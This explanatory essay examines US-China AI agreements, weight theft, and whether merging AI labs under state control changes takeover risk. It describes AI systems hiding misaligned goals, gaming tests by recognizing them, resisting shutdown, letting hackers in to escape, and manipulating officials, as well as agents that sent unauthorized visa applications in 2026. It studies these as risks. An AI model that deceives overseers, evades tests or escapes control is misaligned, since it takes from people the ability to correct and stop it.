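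Distillation is a much weaker tool than theft. A thief who took the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 could run that secret model at once. Distillation copies how a model behaves but not its weights, so the copier still needs chips to train its own model. It also takes millions of requests, which leave records, so the American company can detect and block them. Because the copier needs access to the original model, a lab can protect an unreleased model by keeping outsiders from using it. Distillation can therefore help China follow American labs closely, but it is unlikely to give China a model they have not released.

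In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom the Harrises cite, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers while arranging work with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account, and Google did not notice for months. His case supports Aschenbrenner's warning about weak security at the labs, but the files described how to build computing systems and did not contain model weights.

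Nobody has publicly documented a Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights. The Cairo Review suggests that officials may have restricted Claude Fable 5 because they had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, but says this was probably not the main reason. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a successful spy would stay quiet and a lab might never find out.

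### Agreements during a chip dispute

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same commitments a day later but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

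Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give. But the channel addresses a real problem. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that officials would have little time to find out which it was. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese company's network during a test, for instance, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of the American government. Xiao had recommended exploring such a channel as one of several small steps, because she thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic when trust was so low.

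In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Their militaries also met in Washington early that month to discuss crisis communication, and later in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such talks could help the two sides handle an incident caused by a military AI system, although AI was not their stated subject.

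Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version would allow an AI to act alone in smaller operations.

VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying only that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By comparison, the White House stated in writing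 in November 2024 that Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but is much easier to deny or reinterpret.

In a decisive step in *AI 2027*, commanders on both sides take humans out of the loop because each fears the other's weapons. A promise to keep a human involved may not prevent this. Liao told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour would satisfy Bessent's wording but exercise very little judgement.

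Rivalry does not prevent every kind of agreement. Washington released its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport and promised more cooperation on AI. These understandings may have survived the dispute because they required so little. A warning channel helps both countries without slowing AI progress in either, and nobody can check whether a human was involved in a military decision.

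Neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on training or on the use of its most capable models, so the diplomacy of 2026 has not tested whether they would accept the mutual restraint that game theorists describe. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Cairo Review had predicted narrow understandings about incidents and catastrophic risks while the competition over capabilities continued. The planned exchange on testing could go further if either country shared results for a model it had not yet released, because that would give its rival useful information.

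## Whether state control makes AI takeover more or less likely

If Washington merged the leading labs into one project under its command, as in the strongest form of Aschenbrenner's forecast, government control could reduce the risk at some steps of a takeover scenario and increase it at others. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 learns the wrong goals in training and researchers see signs of it. Their warning has to reach people who can shut the model down, those people have to decide to do it, and the shutdown has to work. If any of this fails, the danger depends on how much force and influence the model can get.

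Two works study such a project closely. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, compares a single project with several. It guesses that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but is very unsure. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has centralized AGI development and proposes seven safeguards, drawing on interviews with experts. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize.

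### Fewer projects and fewer people watching

Merging the labs would leave fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each project has a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned AI that nobody catches, and the projects fail independently, the chance of at least one such failure is 27 percent with three projects (1 − 0.9³) and 41 percent with five. But frontier labs train their models in similar ways, so they would probably miss some of the same problems. If they always failed together, the risk with five projects would be the same 10 percent as with one.

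A merger would also remove one reason to skip tests, because no American competitor could overtake the project while it tested a model. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also encourage caution, since it gives labs reasons to find faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products. But customers can only reward safety they can see. They notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but not when a model is only pretending to be well behaved, which is the failure that matters most in *AI 2027*.

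Competitors are also among the few outsiders skilled enough to recognize a misaligned model. In the 2026 variant of the scenario, a competitor's model examines Agent-4 before the president has it switched off. A single project would have no competitor to do this. If a lab's own staff caught half of all misaligned models and outsiders caught 30 percent of the rest, 35 percent would go undetected. A secret project without those outsiders would have to raise its own detection rate from 50 to 65 percent to do as well.

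### From a warning to an order to stop

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee exists because someone leaked the safety team's memo to a newspaper. If the research were classified, the same leak could be a serious crime. Security clearance requirements might also remove the staff most likely to object, as they do in the story.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants official channels that would make such a leak unnecessary. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. For emergencies, she recommends something like CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could anonymously take the dispute to a panel of experts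 through a representative. She acknowledges that it is unclear whether existing law would protect them from retaliation.

A warning could spread faster through these channels than through a leak, but it would mostly reach people inside the government. If the president and the project's leaders wanted to continue, few people outside it would know there was anything to object to.

A government project would have an advantage once the warning arrived. Companies set limits beyond which they promise to stop, but a company that stops may lose to one with looser limits. A single project could apply one set of limits without fear of losing, at least to American competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. The staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and more senior people would have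 to approve longer pauses.

She wants Congress to give a civilian-led board of technical experts binding powers over the largest decisions. Staff would have to give the board evidence that a new model was safe before using it, even internally. If they could not, the project would stop. The table is an interpretation of how several of her proposals would apply to the events of *AI 2027*.

| Safeguard | Where it would act in *AI 2027* | How it could fail |
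|---|---|---|
| Junior staff can halt training | While OpenBrain trains Agent-4 | A model that hides its goals gives them no reason to |
| The board must approve internal use | Before Agent-4 starts doing research | The model behaves well in tests because it recognizes them |
| Experts hear staff who dissent | When the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 | The experts fear China as much as the managers do |
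| A hard limit on how far AI speeds up research | Before Agent-4 does a year's work every week | Leaders raise the limit when a rival gets close |
| A separate division assesses rivals' progress | When officials hear that DeepCent is two months behind | The report is true, as it is in the story |

Hastings-Woodhouse's voting rule could have changed the outcome of the race ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. She suggests requiring a supermajority for decisions such as using a newly trained model internally or resuming training after a pause. She does not specify its size, but if continuing had required two-thirds of the votes, the committee would have been one vote short and had to stop. A private company could adopt the same rule, but its owners could drop it more easily than a president could ignore an act of Congress.

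American precedents for such a board are mixed. The law lets the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board enter nuclear weapons facilities, and the Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules. Neither oversees a technology that the president believes he must get before a rival does.

An order to stop might also fail. Agent-4 does not resist being shut down in the slowdown ending, but the AI Futures Project has said it is plausible that it would not "go down without a fight". Hastings-Woodhouse proposes isolating the data centres from outside networks. This would make them harder to attack, but nobody could switch them off remotely, so the president would have to give the order to a designated person inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep that person away from the model while on duty, so that it could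 not manipulate them.

Even a successful shutdown helps only if researchers can then build a safer system. The slowdown ending allows about three months for this. MIRI is a research institute known for its view that aligning superintelligence is extremely difficult. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". If building a safer system took three years, even the two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for would be too short.

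Hastings-Woodhouse is not much more optimistic. She thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone knows how to show they are safe. A project that followed her rules would then have to wait, without knowing for how long. Her safeguards therefore depend on the government accepting a long delay, even though it probably centralized the work to finish first.

A government could have much of the authority to stop AI development without merging the companies. Forethought suggests that several companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Or a central project could train and test the largest models, then share slightly weaker ones with companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought thinks how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

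### The lead over China and the risk of theft

A government with a secure lead could more easily accept delay. Pooling Western computing power in a national project could lengthen the American lead, but Forethought notes that China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan to slow the project. Bureaucracy and the lack of competition might slow it too. Forethought is unsure how these effects balance out, but guesses that racing between the two countries would intensify. A national project would also be an obvious target for the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

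Forethought shares Futerman's worry that a government that centralized AI to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. In *AI 2027*, the extra months of lead would affect the outcome only through the committee's vote. If the political pressure moved one vote against pausing, the extra months would make no difference.

If China stole a misaligned AI, copies of it could be running in both countries. The Chinese officials running theirs might not know about the warning signs that had worried its American developers, and the theft would leave America less time to pause. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and better access to government security. But spies would have more reason to attack it, and a large enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought concludes that centralizing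 would probably stop weaker thieves but might not make theft by China any less likely.

The government could also help several companies protect their models, as the Harrises recommend. Forethought thinks this would probably be enough but admits that its researchers are not security experts. If only a single guarded project can keep out a foreign intelligence service, the case for merging the labs becomes much stronger. Even then, ordinary security might not stop a model that tried to escape, as in the 2026 variant, where Agent-4 deliberately lets the hackers in.

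Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), presented as work in progress, considers whether several governments should build AGI together. A joint project could reduce the incentive to race, but one limited to American allies might alarm Beijing as much as a national project would.

### What an undetected AI could reach

If every check failed, a government project might give a misaligned AI access to military force sooner, because officials directing the research could ask for weapons software before the model had been in ordinary use for years. But a government in charge could also keep the model away from weapons, and the Pentagon has shown that it can put frontier models into military systems without running a lab. Most of this danger therefore comes from military use, with or without state control.

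Hastings-Woodhouse's board would decide whether a model could have access to new systems or data, but would have no say over how the government used AI for strategic purposes. This leaves a gap, because connecting a model to military command systems is both a technical risk and a strategic choice. She recognizes that there is no clear line between the two. A president could argue that the decision was strategic and bypass the board.

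Forethought worries most about concentrated power. The president and other officials have limited time, so they would work more closely with one project than they could with five, and the government would become less independent of it. One danger is a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in an AI to serve a particular person. Competing labs might find it, but in a single project most of the people with the skill to look for it would work for whoever had put it there.

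A misaligned AI would benefit from the same conditions. Outsiders who could discover an AI's loyalty to a person might also discover goals it had developed by itself. If all senior officials took advice from one project's model, they would have no equally capable system to check that advice against. The AI would also have fewer people to win over. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence by winning people over with its advice.

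Private labs could also end up with too much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. That project might belong to a company. If one American lab would pull far ahead anyway, state control would concentrate power less than it first appears to, because the alternative would be a single dominant lab rather than several labs watching one another.

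Forethought judges against centralizing mainly because of the risk of a human dictatorship. It does not think a single project would reduce takeover risk by much, and it puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent. It has not modelled how the two risks compare, but the comparison depends on how high takeover risk is to begin with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that centralizing cuts takeover risk by an eighth and adds three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad, centralizing is harmful overall when takeover risk starts at 8 percent, because that risk falls by only one point, but worthwhile when it starts at 40 percent, because it falls by five. Someone more worried about misalignment could therefore accept Forethought's reasoning and still favour a single project.

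### Public ownership

Most political arguments about nationalizing AI concern money, jobs and freedom. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and government stakes. He argues that officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that competition is better at discovering what works. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes or general regulation.

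This argument also applies to safety research. If officials chose one alignment method and it failed, there might be no other American lab working on a better one. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this risk by giving each line of safety research its own team. Thierer wants to protect innovation, but innovation also brings dangerous models sooner, so someone who fears a takeover might see slower progress under government control as a benefit.

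In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the labs without paying for them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He argues that the public cannot see into the labs, so it cannot tell whether warnings of extinction are honest or a way to attract investors. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, although it no longer allows the government to requisition property.

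Ackerman has a good point about visibility, but government ownership would not necessarily provide it. After 1946, the government owned the plants that made material for nuclear weapons and kept them far more secret than most private companies could. Seizing the labs might also tie them more closely to the security agencies, and Ackerman fears those ties too. Outsiders would see more only if the law gave independent inspectors access, which Congress could also require at private labs.

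He also criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would have regulators block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, limits he considers far too high. For an AI takeover, when regulators can act matters more than the limits, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally for weeks without releasing it. A regulator who could act only at release would have missed that internal use, and a government owner might also miss it if it inspected only finished products.

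### Evidence from role-playing games

Some researchers have used games to study what governments and labs might do under pressure. The largest published study, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), draws on the experience of people who ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising over four years. The game usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). A full game takes four to five hours.

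The AI Futures Project has run its own game more than 30 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts at the point their scenario reaches in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen its weights.

A participant in two of these games reported opposite endings. In one, the American president was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect a real one to be. He led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the AIs won easily. China's leaders were the worried and competent ones in that game, but they could not persuade an unworried United States to stop, because America had more computing power and China had little to offer in return.

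Those results suggest that authority to stop helps little unless the government that has it wants to use it and can persuade its rival to stop too. But two games are too few to establish this. The person playing the AI draws its goals partly by chance, so the games may have differed in the AI's goals as well as in their leaders. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so the result may also reflect how one person played China.

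The American labs in the second game also failed to detect that the AI was seeking power, which is plausible. They tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. During a struggle inside one lab, control came to depend on who had physical access to the computers and could write the AI's instructions. A government that took over a lab might face a similar struggle among its own officials, whoever was legally in charge.

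Games like these are better at revealing possible mistakes than at estimating probabilities. The designers choose the starting date, the theft and each player's powers, so how often players seize a lab reflects the game's rules and the players' tastes as much as how governments would behave. A player who seizes a lab does not have to win over its shareholders or defend the decision in court, and has only a few hours for diplomacy that might take years. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing a rogue AI in a session with about a dozen people, in which one man represented everyone working on AI safety.

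The games also cannot independently confirm *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project drew on such games to write the scenario, and its later games start from the situation the scenario describes. If players then race or lose control in similar ways, this may only show that the designers have been consistent.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Real AI systems also acted without authorization in 2026. During tests, for example, Anthropic's agents sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Incidents that year led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training.

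The agents that sent the visa applications were running in a private company's tests, with no military operator directing them, when they affected a real government system. An AI can therefore escape the limits its developers meant to set even when no military controls it. But sending incomplete visa applications is far less serious than a takeover. An agent can do something unauthorized because it misunderstood a task or because a test had poor safeguards, without having any lasting goal of its own.

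The companies' pauses are modest evidence that private labs can act on a warning without a government in charge, but they do not show that a lab would stop if the warning were ambiguous and a competitor were two months behind. The visa case also shows that outside contact can help, because a mistake on a government website leaves a record that another organization can find. If the mistake were inside a closed military network, it might be visible only to the people responsible for it.

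These cases cannot show whether companies or governments are more dangerous operators. Labs do most of the training and testing, so most incidents would happen there even if government projects were less safe. For example, one incident in 100,000 military tests would be ten times the rate of ten incidents in ten million company tests. Governments may also keep their incidents secret, and Anthropic cannot see how its own models behave on the Pentagon's classified systems. A fair comparison would need the number of tests and incidents for similar models with similar freedom to act.
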